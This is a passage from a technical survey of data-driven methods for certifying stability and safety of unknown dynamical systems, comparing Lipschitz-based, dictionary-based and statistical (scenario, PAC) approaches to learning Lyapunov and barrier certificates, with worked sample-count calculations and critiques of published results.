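The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a general theorem. Its conclusion is stronger than a statistical guarantee, which allows the condition to fail on a small share of states, but it requires knowing $L$ and being able to start the system at any chosen state.

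### Fitting a model and bounding its error

In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) fit a network $\varphi(x,u)$ to samples of the velocity $f(x,u)$. They then train a Lyapunov function and a controller on the fitted model, as Chang and colleagues did with the true equations. They must still show that the result holds for the real system.

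The fitted model's error is easy to measure at a sampled pair $(y,v)$ of state and input. For an unsampled pair $(x,u)$, the argument takes a detour through the nearest sample:

$$\|f(x,u)-\varphi(x,u)\|\le\|f(x,u)-f(y,v)\|+\|f(y,v)-\varphi(y,v)\|+\|\varphi(y,v)-\varphi(x,u)\|\le K_f\delta+\alpha+K_\varphi\delta .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest error at any sample, $\delta$ is the greatest distance from any pair to its nearest sample, and $K_f$ and $K_\varphi$ are Lipschitz constants of the real system and the model.

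Now let $M$ be the steepest slope of $V$ in the region. The rates at which $V$ changes on the real system and on the model differ by $\nabla V\cdot(f-\varphi)$, which is at most $M$ times the model's error. Zhou and colleagues choose a margin $\beta$ larger than $M(K_f\delta+\alpha+K_\varphi\delta)$ and require $V$ to fall faster than $\beta$ on the model. It follows that

$$\nabla V\cdot f\le\nabla V\cdot\varphi+M\,\|f-\varphi\|<-\beta+\beta=0 .$$

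The model is an explicit formula, so dReal can check both $M$ and the stronger condition at every state. A program called LipSDP computes $K_\varphi$ from the network's weights, and $\alpha$ comes from the data. Only $K_f$ concerns how the real system behaves between samples, and the method assumes that $K_f$ is known. The training loss also penalises steep slopes in $V$, because a smaller $M$ permits a smaller $\beta$.

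The condition with the margin cannot hold near the goal, because the rate at which $V$ falls shrinks to zero there. For example, if $\dot x=-x$ and $V=x^2$, then $\dot V=-2x^2$, which is below −0.02 only where $|x|>0.1$. The proof must therefore exclude a small ball around the goal. Chang and colleagues excluded such a ball because of numerical problems, but here the model's error also sets a minimum size for it.

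To conclude that the system reaches the goal itself, Zhou and colleagues assume that the linearised equations at the goal are known. They also assume that the excluded ball and a level set of $V$ around it lie inside a region of attraction certified by a quadratic Lyapunov function from the linearised system. Without these assumptions, they can conclude only that trajectories reach the ball.

They tested the method on three systems: the Van der Pol oscillator (a standard two-state example without an input), a wheeled robot following a circular path, and the inverted pendulum.

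| System | Radius of region | $K_f$ | $K_\varphi$ | $\delta$ | $\alpha$ | $M$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 1.2 | – | – | 9 million samples | 0.0085 | – | – |
| Path following | 0.8 | 45 | 108 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 4.43 | 0.1 |
| Pendulum | 4 | 33.2 | 634 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The certified regions of attraction were larger than those of LQR. For the oscillator, the region was also comparable to one computed from the true equations. The experimenters had those equations, so they checked all three certificates against the real dynamics and found them valid.

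In the pendulum's row, the error bound times $M$ is 0.0196, just under the margin of 0.02. Most of the error bound comes from the fitted network, which is up to 19 times as steep as the pendulum's dynamics. Zhou and colleagues prove that a network exists with nearly the same Lipschitz constant as the real system, but ordinary training did not produce one.

The values of $\delta$ in the last two rows are hard to believe. For the pendulum, the samples have to cover a disc of states with radius 4 and torques from −20 to 20, a volume of about 2,000. A ball of radius 0.00005 has a volume of about $5\times10^{-13}$, so covering this space takes at least $3.8\times10^{15}$ samples. The same calculation gives almost five trillion samples for the path-following robot. Even if the samples covered only the torques the final controller would choose, the pendulum would need more than six billion. The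 certificates passed the check against the true equations, but for these two systems the data probably did not prove them.

### How the cost grows with dimension

If a system has $K_f=K_\varphi=10$ and $M=1$, the model fits its samples almost perfectly, and the margin is just above 0.2, then every point must lie within $\delta=0.01$ of a sample. Suppose each variable runs from −1 to 1 and the samples sit at the centres of equal cells. In a $d$-dimensional cell of width $s$, the points farthest from the sample are the corners, at distance $s\sqrt d/2$.

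| Dimensions | Cells per axis | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 142 | 20,164 |
| 3 | 174 | 5.3 million |
| 4 | 200 | 1.6 billion |

Inputs count as dimensions here, so a system with three state variables and one motor already needs the number of samples in the last row. If $V$ fell only half as fast and the margin had to shrink to 0.1, the four-dimensional grid would need 16 times as many samples. A faster computer doesn't help much with this growth. Samari and colleagues conclude that such methods mainly suit simulators, where it is feasible to run the system repeatedly from chosen states.

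### Sampling only where the proof fails

A uniform grid has to be dense enough for the most difficult state in the region, and it uses that density everywhere. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, avoid this by adding samples only where the proof needs them. They also do without a fitted model. If the system has velocity $\bar y$ at a sampled state $\bar x$, then at any other state

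$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)\le\nabla V(x)\cdot\bar y+\|\nabla V(x)\|\,L\,\|x-\bar x\| .$$

The right-hand side contains only the known function $V$, a recorded velocity and the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the closed-loop system, so a solver can evaluate it everywhere. Wherever the right-hand side is negative, $V$ provably decreases.

The bound uses the slope of $V$ at the state $x$ and the distance from $x$ to the sample $\bar x$, whereas a uniform grid uses the worst case of both. For $\dot x=-x$ and $V=x^2/2$, the bound is negative whenever $|x-\bar x|<\bar x/L$. With $L=1$, a single sample at 0.55 is enough to prove the decrease condition for every state from 0.1 to 1. A uniform grid with worst-case constants needs 41 samples, because it has to be fine enough for the states near 0.1, where $V$ falls most slowly. If the user knows only that $L$ is at most 10, the bound requires 12 samples and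 the uniform grid requires 446.

The search works as follows:

1. The method samples a coarse grid, with six points per axis, and fits a candidate $V$ to it.
2. It joins the sampled states into triangles, or tetrahedra in three dimensions.
3. For each triangle, dReal looks for a state at which the bounds from all the corners fail to be negative.
4. If dReal finds one, the method measures the system's velocity there. If $V$ does not fall at that state, the candidate is wrong and the learner proposes another.
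5. If $V$ does fall there, the triangle was merely too large, and the new sample splits it into smaller ones.

On the Van der Pol oscillator, this took 488 samples and 1.6 seconds, while Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples. (The paper's text gives 479 samples, but its results table gives 488.) The triangles ranged from 0.02 to 0.58 across, which shows that some regions were much harder to certify than others. Both methods certified roughly the same neighbourhood of the goal.

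The comparison somewhat favors the newer method. Zhou and colleagues also used their 9 million samples to train a model from which they can learn controllers, whereas Hsieh and colleagues certify a system whose controller is already fixed. Hsieh and colleagues also used a separate Lipschitz constant for each triangle, which requires knowing more about the system than a single constant for the whole region does. But a gap of more than 18,000 times is too large for these differences to explain, and most of it plausibly comes from sampling unevenly.

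A result on a closely related problem helps to explain the saving. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz studied how many evaluations it takes to find the maximum of a Lipschitz function $g$ and certify it to accuracy $\varepsilon$. Bachoc and colleagues proved that the best possible number is nearly proportional to

$$\int\frac{dx}{(\max g-g(x)+\varepsilon)^d}.$$

States where $g$ is far below its maximum add little to this integral. For a certificate, these are the states where $V$ falls quickly. But if $V$ falls slowly over a wide area, the power $d$ again makes the number of samples needed grow with dimension, and no choice of sampling points avoids this.

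A large Lipschitz constant can also prevent a proof. Hsieh and colleagues tried to certify the closed loop formed by a pendulum and the controller that Zhou and colleagues had trained for it. The search stopped after 78,182 samples without a proof, although a check with the equations showed that the candidate was a valid Lyapunov function. The closed loop's Lipschitz constant was 12,752, whereas Zhou and colleagues had obtained a constant of 33 by treating the torque as a separate input. Their controller changes the torque very sharply as the pendulum's state changes, so substituting the controller into the equations multiplies the constant by almost 400. Keeping the input separate avoids the large constant but adds a dimension to the grid.

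Of eight polynomial benchmarks, the method certified seven out to radius 1 and radius 5, but only four out to radius 10. On one two-dimensional system, the Lipschitz constant rose from 7 to 3,577 to 57,063 over these radii, and the sample count rose from 1,111 to 92,708 and then exceeded the limit of 500,000. The method failed on one three-dimensional system at every radius. In every failed run, the last candidate was a Lyapunov function, but the method could not prove it.

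### The termination guarantee

Many learner-verifier loops can run forever. Hsieh and colleagues guarantee that theirs stops, provided $V$ is linear in its parameters. They used $V(x)=\tfrac12x^\top\Theta x$, where the parameters are the entries of the matrix $\Theta$. Each sampled state imposes linear inequalities on $\Theta$, so the valid choices form a convex set. The learner proposes a point at the centre of the remaining choices, and each counterexample removes that point and everything on one side of it. After a computable number of rounds, either the loop has found a certificate or the set of valid choices is too small to contain a ball of a chosen radius $\gamma$.

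A neural network with trainable hidden layers is not linear in its weights, so the guarantee does not extend to the networks used elsewhere in this field. The loop may also stop without proving or refuting a candidate at the chosen resolution, as happened with the pendulum.

The experiments allowed 40 rounds, too few for a negative verdict to rule out anything. For two state variables, the published formula gives $\gamma\approx0.45$ after 40 rounds, and the parameters range over a cube that can hold balls of radius at most 0.5. Any ball of radius 0.45 inside that cube contains $\Theta=0$, which is never a Lyapunov function. Reducing $\gamma$ to 0.1 takes almost 9,000 rounds. This worst-case bound did not affect the successful runs, which needed at most seven rounds.

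### Recovering the dynamics from one trajectory

A Lipschitz constant gives little information about a system, so the proof needs many samples. Knowing more about the form of the equations can make far fewer samples sufficient. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a list of terms, called a dictionary, that contains every term in the true equations. Extra terms do no harm. The next state is then $x^+=A\,d(x)$, where the vector $d(x)$ holds the values of the listed terms and only the coefficient matrix $A$ is unknown.

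Put the term values along one recorded trajectory into the columns of a matrix $D$, and the corresponding next states into the columns of $X^+$. Then $X^+=AD$. If the rows of $D$ are linearly independent, there is a matrix $Q$ with $DQ=I$, and so

$$A=X^+Q .$$

With noise-free data, this is the true matrix. Suppose a system follows $s^+=0.9s-0.1s^3$ and the dictionary is $\{s,s^3\}$. A run from 1 goes to 0.8 and then to 0.6688. This gives two equations for the coefficients $a$ of $s$ and $b$ of $s^3$, $a+b=0.8$ and $0.8a+0.512b=0.6688$, whose only solution is $a=0.9$ and $b=-0.1$. No error margin is necessary, and an ordinary solver can verify a certificate as if the equations were known. The approach extends a 2005 result about linear systems by the control theorist Jan Willems and colleagues.

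The proof depends on the dictionary containing every term in the system. Suppose the same system also has a term, $0.05s^2$, that the dictionary lacks. The run from 1 then goes to 0.85 and 0.7397, and the two-term model fits both transitions perfectly with $a=0.923$ and $b=-0.073$. At $s=-1$ this model predicts −0.85, but the system moves to −0.75. A third transition would have shown a discrepancy of only 0.0006, which a little sensor noise could hide. In the experiments of Wooding and colleagues, each trajectory's length exceeded the number of dictionary terms by only one, so at most one transition was left to test whether a term was missing.

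Wooding and colleagues cite, but did not test, extensions for noisy data and for missing terms of bounded size. For the latter, the user again has to know a bound on the missing terms.

### Barriers that may dip for a few steps

Wooding and colleagues use the recovered equations to verify a neural barrier function in discrete time. The conventional condition in their comparison is that $h$ never falls from one step to the next. Theirs allows $h$ to fall for up to $k-1$ steps, as long as it has recovered by step $k$. With $f^k$ for the state after $k$ steps, the conditions are

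$$\begin{aligned}
h(x)&\ge0 &&\text{on starting states},\\
h(x)&<-(k-1)\varepsilon &&\text{on forbidden states},\\
h(f(x))&\ge h(x)-\varepsilon &&\text{wherever } h(x)\ge-(k-1)\varepsilon,\\
h(f^k(x))&\ge h(x) &&\text{wherever } h(x)\ge0 .
\end{aligned}$$

A trajectory starts with $h\ge0$. By the last condition, $h$ is at least zero again at steps $k$, $2k$, $3k$ and so on. Between those steps it can fall at most $k-1$ times, by at most $\varepsilon$ each time, so it never gets below $-(k-1)\varepsilon$. Every forbidden state has a value below that, so the trajectory never reaches one. For example, with $k=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $h$ could take the values 0.02, −0.06, 0.03 and −0.04, while every forbidden state has a value below −0.1. The method is called $k$-induction, and it came to control theory from software verification.

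The three test systems each have two state variables that range from −2 to 2.

| System | Terms in dictionary | Trajectory length | $k$ | Hidden units | Rounds to a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Pendulum with a fixed controller | 4 | 5 | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| Exponential and trigonometric terms | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In each case, the solver also checked the finished function against the conventional condition and found a state that violated it. Wooding and colleagues take this as evidence that the relaxation was needed. It shows that these functions need it, but they were trained to meet the relaxed conditions, and another function might satisfy the conventional one. The researchers also report that relaxed certificates generally took fewer rounds to find, which is better evidence that the relaxation helps.

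The proofs don't account for trajectories that leave the box. The theorem assumes that the system maps its state space into itself, but the solver checks the conditions only inside the box. In the third system, a simulation from the paper's starting point, $(0.5,-1)$, leaves the box after about 19 steps. The certificate covers that run until it leaves, but it doesn't rule out that the run later re-enters the box and reaches the forbidden region. An extra check that trajectories stay inside the box, or cannot re-enter it, would close this gap.

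The three methods compare as follows.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Hsieh and colleagues | Wooding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be known | Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, linearised equations at the goal | Lipschitz constant of the closed loop | Every term that may occur in the equations |
| Data | Exact velocities throughout the space of states and inputs | Exact velocities at states chosen during the search | One noise-free trajectory |
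| Conclusion | Stability under a learned controller | $V$ falls everywhere outside a small ball, for a given controller | Safety at the sampled instants, while the state stays in the box |
| Samples | 9 million for Van der Pol | 488 for Van der Pol | 5 to 7 states |

Both methods that rely on a Lipschitz constant assume exact velocities. A simulator that returns only the next state allows only finite-difference estimates of the velocities, and the margin in the proof would have to include a bound on the error in these estimates.

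### Where a Lipschitz constant could come from

The constants in these experiments came from the systems' equations. Zhou and colleagues bounded the derivatives of the path-following robot's true dynamics. Their constant for the pendulum, 33.214, equals $\sqrt{19.62^2+2.67^2+26.67^2}$, and these three numbers are the coefficients in the pendulum's equation of motion. Hsieh and colleagues computed a derivative bound for each triangle in nearly all their benchmarks. The results therefore show how many samples a proof takes once the constant is known, but no one in these experiments certified a system whose equations were actually unknown.

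Data alone cannot establish the Lipschitz constant, because a finite sample may miss the place where the slope is steepest. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that as long as some points remain unsampled, the data support a lower confidence bound on the constant but no upper bound.

Estimating the Lipschitz constant $L$ from samples can produce a false certificate. Suppose $\dot x=-x$, except for a bump between $x=0.500$ and $x=0.501$ that raises the velocity from −0.5 to 0.1 and lets it drop back. Samples spaced exactly 0.001 apart can land on both ends of the bump and miss the inside. Every measured slope then has magnitude 1, which gives the estimate $L=1$, although the true constant is about 1,200. With $L=1$, the function $V=x^2$ passes the check, but the real system, started at $x=1$, gets stuck inside the bump and never reaches the origin.

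Real controllers produce similar shapes. The pendulum controller that Zhou and colleagues trained mostly switches from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other within a strip less than 0.1 wide, which covers about 1 per cent of the region. Two samples give the constant of 12,752 only if they lie close together near the middle of this strip.

Several methods estimate the Lipschitz constant. The simplest computes the slope between many pairs of states and takes the largest. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does this for the dynamics and acknowledges that the result is a lower bound on the true constant. The stated confidence in its certificates accounts for the sampling of states but not for the chance that the estimated constant is too low.

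*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) fits a probability distribution to the sampled slopes and picks a value that should exceed the true constant with high probability. Its worst-case bound on the chance that $n$ samples miss the constant by more than a tolerance $\tau$ has the form $3\exp(-n\,c\,\tau^{2d-1})$, where $c$ depends on the dimension $d$. For $\tau=0.1$, going from two dimensions to four shrinks the factor $\tau^{2d-1}$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$, so the method would need 10,000 times as many samples for the same bound even if $c$ stayed the same. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) also shows that estimation from random samples gets harder as the dimension grows, whatever the function. One reason is that random points in a high-dimensional space are usually far apart, so the slope between them averages over a long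 distance and hides any steep part.

*On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) presents a faster estimator that also handles noisy measurements. Its estimates converge to the true constant as the amount of data grows. Hsieh and colleagues suggest building such estimators into their search. But without further assumptions about the function, convergence does not guarantee that an estimate from finite data is high enough.

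If the constant is estimated, the proof shows only that either $V$ falls everywhere in the region or the estimate was too low. This is weaker than "certified" suggests, but it is still useful because the proof rests on a single assumed number, which engineers can often bound without the full equations. For example, if they know the form of the pendulum's equation, and know its mass, length and friction to within 10 per cent, the worst combination of those values raises the constant modestly, from 33.2 to 42.8. However, the system is no longer a complete black box if they know the form of its equation.

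The controller's share of the constant is even easier to bound. A learned controller is a network with known weights, so software can bound its slope. Combining that bound with the constant of the uncontrolled system gives a bound for the closed loop. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* suggests this as an alternative to sampling. It would account for the pendulum's narrow strip, but it cannot make the resulting constant smaller.

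A user can also multiply the estimate by a safety factor. On a uniform grid where the Lipschitz terms dominate the margin, doubling every constant multiplies the number of samples by $2^d$, or 16 in four dimensions. No factor is guaranteed to be large enough, and the bump in the example would have required a factor of 1,200. If new data contain even one pair of states with a steeper slope between them, the assumed constant is too small. A monitor could check for such pairs while the system runs and withdraw the certificate when it finds one.

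Some systems have structure that makes the constant unnecessary. Samari and colleagues describe monotone systems, in which trajectories that start in order stay in order. In some traffic networks, for example, adding cars at the start never leads to fewer cars later. In a monotone system, the successors of two sampled states bound the successor of any state that lies between them in every variable. Someone still has to know that the system is monotone, because a finite sample can refute this but not prove it.

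Methods based on Lipschitz constants cannot yet handle impacts. Velocities jump at the moment of contact, so the system has no finite Lipschitz constant, and no number of samples is enough unless the proof treats that moment separately.

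## Statistical guarantees from finite data

Without a Lipschitz constant or a list of the terms in the equations, we cannot rule out failures at unsampled states, but we can still bound how often they happen. Such a bound has the form "with confidence $1-\delta$, the certificate fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$". Here $\varepsilon$ limits the chance that a new random case breaks a condition, and $\delta$ is the chance that the data were so unrepresentative that the stated $\varepsilon$ is too low.

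### The plain test

Suppose an engineer has finished training, runs the system $N$ more times from independent random starting states, and sees no failure. If the true failure probability were $\varepsilon$, a clean result would have probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$\varepsilon=1-\delta^{1/N}\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

With 1,000 trajectories and $\delta=0.001$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.7 per cent. Reducing $\delta$ to one in a million with the same number of trajectories only doubles $\varepsilon$, but halving $\varepsilon$ at a fixed $\delta$ takes twice as many trajectories.

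A few failures do not ruin the test. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the standard bound for $k$ failures, which is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom Ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}=\delta .$$

One failure in 1,000 raises the bound to 0.92 per cent, and five raise it to 1.6 per cent.

The formula requires fresh test data, so it no longer applies if the engineer repairs the controller after a failed test and runs the same trajectories again. The engineer can compare ten finished candidates on one test set by giving each a tenth of $\delta$, which raises the bound for a test with no failures from 0.69 to 0.92 per cent.

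This calculation does not use a certificate. The same test can bound the probability that a trajectory enters the forbidden set, so it is a baseline for any method that learns a certificate from data.

### Small risks per step

The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on what the experimenter draws at random.

| One random draw | What counts as a failure | What $\varepsilon$ bounds |
|---|---|---|
| A state | The decrease condition fails there | The share of the region where it fails, weighted by the sampling distribution |
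| A transition | One recorded step breaks the condition | The chance that another such step breaks it |
| A trajectory | Any step of the run breaks the condition | The share of runs of the same length with at least one violation |

A low risk per transition can still mean a high risk per trajectory. If each transition fails with probability 0.1 per cent, independently of the others, a trajectory of 1,000 transitions contains a failure with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. Real transitions are not independent, so at the same average failure rate the risk per trajectory could be anywhere from 0.1 per cent, if the failures are concentrated in as few trajectories as possible, to 100 per cent, if every trajectory contains exactly one failure.

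If steps are independent, reducing the risk per 1,000-step run to 1 per cent requires a risk per step of about 0.001 per cent. Certifying that at $\delta=0.001$ takes some 690,000 clean transitions. Testing whole runs takes 691 clean trajectories, about the same amount of simulation, and requires no assumption about how the steps within a run depend on each other.

Sampling states has another problem, because a system does not visit all states equally often. Suppose the goal is at the centre of a disc of radius 1, and the decrease condition fails only in a thin ring between radius 0.03 and 0.044. The ring covers 0.1 per cent of the disc, so the condition would hold at about 99.9 per cent of uniformly sampled states. Yet every trajectory that starts beyond the ring has to cross it to reach the goal.

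### Paying for parameters

The first general bound for certificates learned from trajectories came from Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*. They draw $n$ starting states at random, record the trajectories, and look for a function that satisfies its decrease condition by a margin $\gamma$ along all of them. If they find one with $k$ parameters, the chance that it fails somewhere on a new trajectory is at most of the order

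$$\frac{k\,(\ln n)^3}{\gamma^2\,n}.$$

The bound needs no separate test set, but it grows with the number of parameters, because a flexible function can fit the recorded trajectories without being right about others. This makes the bound useless for a neural network. With 1,000 parameters and 50,000 trajectories, $k/n$ is only 2 per cent, but the logarithmic factor is about 1,270, so the bound is about 25, while a probability can never exceed 1.

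Boffi and colleagues therefore used test sets in their work with neural networks. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot, Minitaur, had to return to standing after a random push. Because its feet strike the ground, they compared $V$ between time steps instead of estimating its rate of change, and they counted a trajectory as a failure if $V$ broke its condition at any of 199 steps. They trained on 50,000 trajectories and tested on another 10,000. Over 30 repetitions, the median upper bound on the failure rate was 1.11 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. With no failures in the test set, the bound would have been 0.05 per cent, so the certificate must have failed on roughly 80 of the test trajectories.

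Boffi and colleagues also derive a result about individual states from the failure rate. If the failing starting states occupy a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the region's volume, they cannot fill a ball of larger volume. Every starting state that is not too near the edge therefore has a successful neighbour within a radius that shrinks with $\varepsilon$. The argument assumes that trajectories which start close together stay close, so $V$ decreases nearly as much along one as along the other. This leaves a ball around the goal where $V$ may fail to decrease. The theory of almost Lyapunov functions, which violate the decrease condition on a small set, gives a similar result.

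In $p$ dimensions the radius of that ball shrinks like $(k/n)^{1/(2p)}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many trajectories in two dimensions and 256 times as many in four. The conversion also uses bounds on how steeply the Lie derivative varies, so it needs the kind of constant that the statistical approach was meant to avoid.

### Paying for the trajectories that mattered

The bound in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) depends on how many trajectories determined the network's final form. This may be only a handful, even if the network has thousands of parameters. The bound belongs to the scenario approach, a body of theory about decisions that satisfy a constraint in every sampled case.

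Their barrier function covers runs of $T$ steps. It meets the usual sign conditions on starting and forbidden states, and it has to satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1})-h(x_t)>-\frac1T\Bigl(\min_{\text{starting}}h-\max_{\text{forbidden}}h\Bigr)$$

at each step. For example, if $h$ is at least 0.5 on starting states and at most −0.5 on forbidden ones, it has to fall by 1 before anything bad happens. Over 100 steps it may then fall by less than 0.01 per step, so the run ends before $h$ gets that low.

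The sign conditions do not involve the dynamics, and training begins with them alone. The implementation checks them on a dense grid of states. The theorem takes them as satisfied, so a strict guarantee would also need a solver to confirm them between grid points. Training on the trajectories then proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm keeps a list of influential trajectories, which is empty at first.
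2. At each step it compares the gradient from the worst trajectory on the list with the gradients from trajectories elsewhere in the data that have at least as large a loss.
3. If one of those gradients points in a conflicting direction, the algorithm follows it and adds its trajectory to the list. Otherwise it follows the gradient from the list.
4. If some trajectories still break the condition when the loss stops improving, the algorithm sets the listed trajectories aside and trains again on the rest. The ones set aside still count towards the total.

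The resulting list is a compression set. Running the algorithm on those trajectories alone would produce the same network.

A simple argument shows why a small compression set gives a good bound. For any fixed choice of $k$ trajectories, the other $N-k$ serve as a fresh test of the network trained on them. A network with failure probability above $\varepsilon$ passes that test with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}$. The algorithm chose the $k$ trajectories after seeing the data, so the bound must allow for every possible choice and every possible $k$, which gives

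$$N\binom Nk(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}=\delta .$$

With $N=1{,}000$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and $k=5$, this yields 4.7 per cent. Rickard and colleagues use a sharper formula, which applies if the algorithm meets some technical conditions that they prove for theirs. It gives these values for the same $N$ and $\delta$:

| Trajectories in the compression set | 0 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 38% |

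The formula does not include the dimension of the system or the size of the network. They affect its result only if they make the compression set larger.

### What the certificate costs

Rickard and colleagues ran each experiment five times, with 1,000 trajectories and $\delta=10^{-5}$. They also applied the plain test directly to the property, without a certificate.

| Task | Bound with certificate | Time | Bound from plain test | Time |
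|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal (2 dimensions) | 2.6% | 15,915 s | 1.1% | 2.5 s |
| Avoid a forbidden set (2 dimensions) | 4.4% | 7,490 s | 1.1% | 6.0 s |
| Reach the goal and avoid the set (2 dimensions) | 3.5% | 14,924 s | 1.1% | 6.0 s |
| Avoid a forbidden set (8 dimensions) | 1.9% | 0.28 s | 1.1% | 2.3 s |
| Avoid a larger set that some runs enter (2 dimensions) | 38.7% | 32,360 s | 3.8% | 4.4 s |

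The eight-dimensional problem was the quickest, apparently because a simple function separates its starting states from its forbidden ones. In the last row, about 1.3 per cent of new trajectories entered the forbidden set, compared with a bound of 38.7 per cent. The bound is loose because the algorithm had to set many trajectories aside. The compression set held about 300 of the 1,000 trajectories, by the formula.

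The plain test gave a tighter bound in every row, so someone who only wants to know how often the system fails is better off using it without a certificate. Holding back data for a test is also competitive for someone who does want a certificate. If an engineer trained a certificate on 500 of the trajectories and it passed on the other 500, the plain formula would give a bound of 2.3 per cent, which is better than all three bounds for the first system. Compression is more attractive when there are too few trajectories to set some aside for a test.

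Paccagnan and colleagues extend the idea to any learning algorithm. Their procedure trains on a small set, adds the unused case that most violates the requirement, and retrains, repeating until all unused cases pass. The size of the final training set then replaces $k$. They contrast this with PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually apply to a controller drawn at random from a distribution and loosen as that distribution moves away from one fixed before seeing the data.

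Unlike a failure rate, a certificate $h$ gives a number for every state, which a safety filter or a monitor can use. But the bound applies only to the closed loop that produced the trajectories. A filter built from $h$ changes the controller's actions and therefore the trajectories, so the filtered system needs its own test.

Rickard and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one that samples separate transitions and uses Lipschitz constants. For an electric motor with two state variables, the earlier method needed 257,149 transitions for 99 per cent confidence. Their method gave a risk of 1 per cent at the same confidence with 1,000 trajectories. On a four-dimensional system, the earlier method would have given practically no confidence even with $10^{19}$ transitions, while theirs gave a risk of 2.0 per cent with 1,000 trajectories. The earlier method is meant to prove more,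 however, because its guarantee rules out any unsafe trajectory.

### Between the sampled instants

These results cover systems that move in steps. In the companion paper, *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025), the same three authors treat continuous motion, which could break the condition between two samples. They require the finite difference of $h$ to meet its limit with an extra margin of

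$$d=\Delta t\,\bigl(C_hL_f+C_fL_h\bigr)\,C_f,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the longest gap between samples and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the finite-difference bound of Yu and colleagues. The margin is exactly twice that bound, since it has to cover the worst moment in the gap and not only its start.

The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is therefore needed again, but only to cover the short stretch between two samples of one trajectory. Because it does not have to cover the space between trajectories, it does not make the number of trajectories grow with dimension. For a two-dimensional model of a jet engine, 1,000 trajectories gave a risk of 1.5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The Lipschitz constants were estimated from samples, so this figure holds only if the estimates were high enough.

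### When the dynamics are random

With random disturbances, a state may be safe on one visit and unsafe on the next. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) separates the risk that depends on the state from the risk due to the disturbance. It guarantees, with confidence $1-\delta$, that at least a share $1-\alpha_1$ of the states in the safe set each have a probability of at least $1-\alpha_2$ of still being in it one step later.

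The simplest of their methods draws independent pairs of a state and a disturbance. It fits a barrier function that is linear in its $m$ coefficients, so that the fit is a linear programme, and it requires

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\alpha_1\alpha_2}\Bigl(\ln\frac1\delta+m+1\Bigr)$$

pairs. The product $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ comes from Markov's inequality. If more than 5 per cent of states had a failure chance above 5 per cent, a random pair would fail more than 0.25 per cent of the time. Bounding the failure rate of random pairs at 0.25 per cent therefore rules this out. For two state variables and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the method needs 15,053 pairs. The plain test is again stricter, since as many transitions without an exit would bound the joint rate at 0.09 per cent.

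A second method tries several disturbances from each state, which requires a simulator that can be reset. In one example, 1,000 states with one disturbance each guaranteed 80 per cent safety for 80 per cent of states, and ten disturbances per state raised the safety figure to 96 per cent. But this took ten times as many transitions, and by the formula above, 10,000 independent pairs would have given about 98 per cent. Trying several disturbances per state therefore makes sense mainly when new states are harder to obtain than new runs from old ones.

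Both methods look for a barrier condition that holds under every disturbance. They succeeded on five of nine test systems and failed on the other four. In one of those, a model of predators and prey, some disturbances do push the state out. The third method uses a stochastic barrier function, which only has to behave well on average:

$$h\le1\text{ everywhere},\qquad h\le0\text{ on unsafe states},\qquad \mathbb E[h(x_{t+1})\mid x_t]\ge h(x_t)-\lambda .$$

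The chance of being safe after one step is then at least $h(x)-\lambda$, so the guarantee varies with the state. This method produced bounds on all nine systems, but it must estimate an average at every sampled state. For the two-dimensional example above, it used 3,764 states with 1,357 successors each, about 5.1 million transitions.

If $\lambda=0$ at every safe state, the result is much stronger, because the system then stays safe forever with probability at least $h(x_0)$. This follows from Ville's inequality. While the system is safe, $1-h$ is nonnegative and its expected next value is no greater than its current value. It starts at $1-h(x_0)$ and reaches at least 1 if the system leaves the safe set, so the probability of ever leaving is at most $1-h(x_0)$. For $h(x_0)=0.95$, this probability is at most 5 per cent.

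Wu and colleagues do not claim this for a black box, because they consider it infeasible to ensure that the condition holds at every state without constants such as Lipschitz bounds. They suggest applying the one-step guarantee again at each step. But with a 95 per cent chance per step, the chance of surviving 100 steps could be as low as 0.6 per cent. They also measure the exceptional 5 per cent of states by volume, and the system may visit those states far more often than their volume suggests, as in the example of the ring.

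*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) faces a similar limit for systems with continuous random noise. It first trains a controller and certificate in the usual way, then adjusts some of the parameters with a linear programme over sampled constraints. The paper recommends this approach for high-dimensional systems and notes that a set of violating states may remain.

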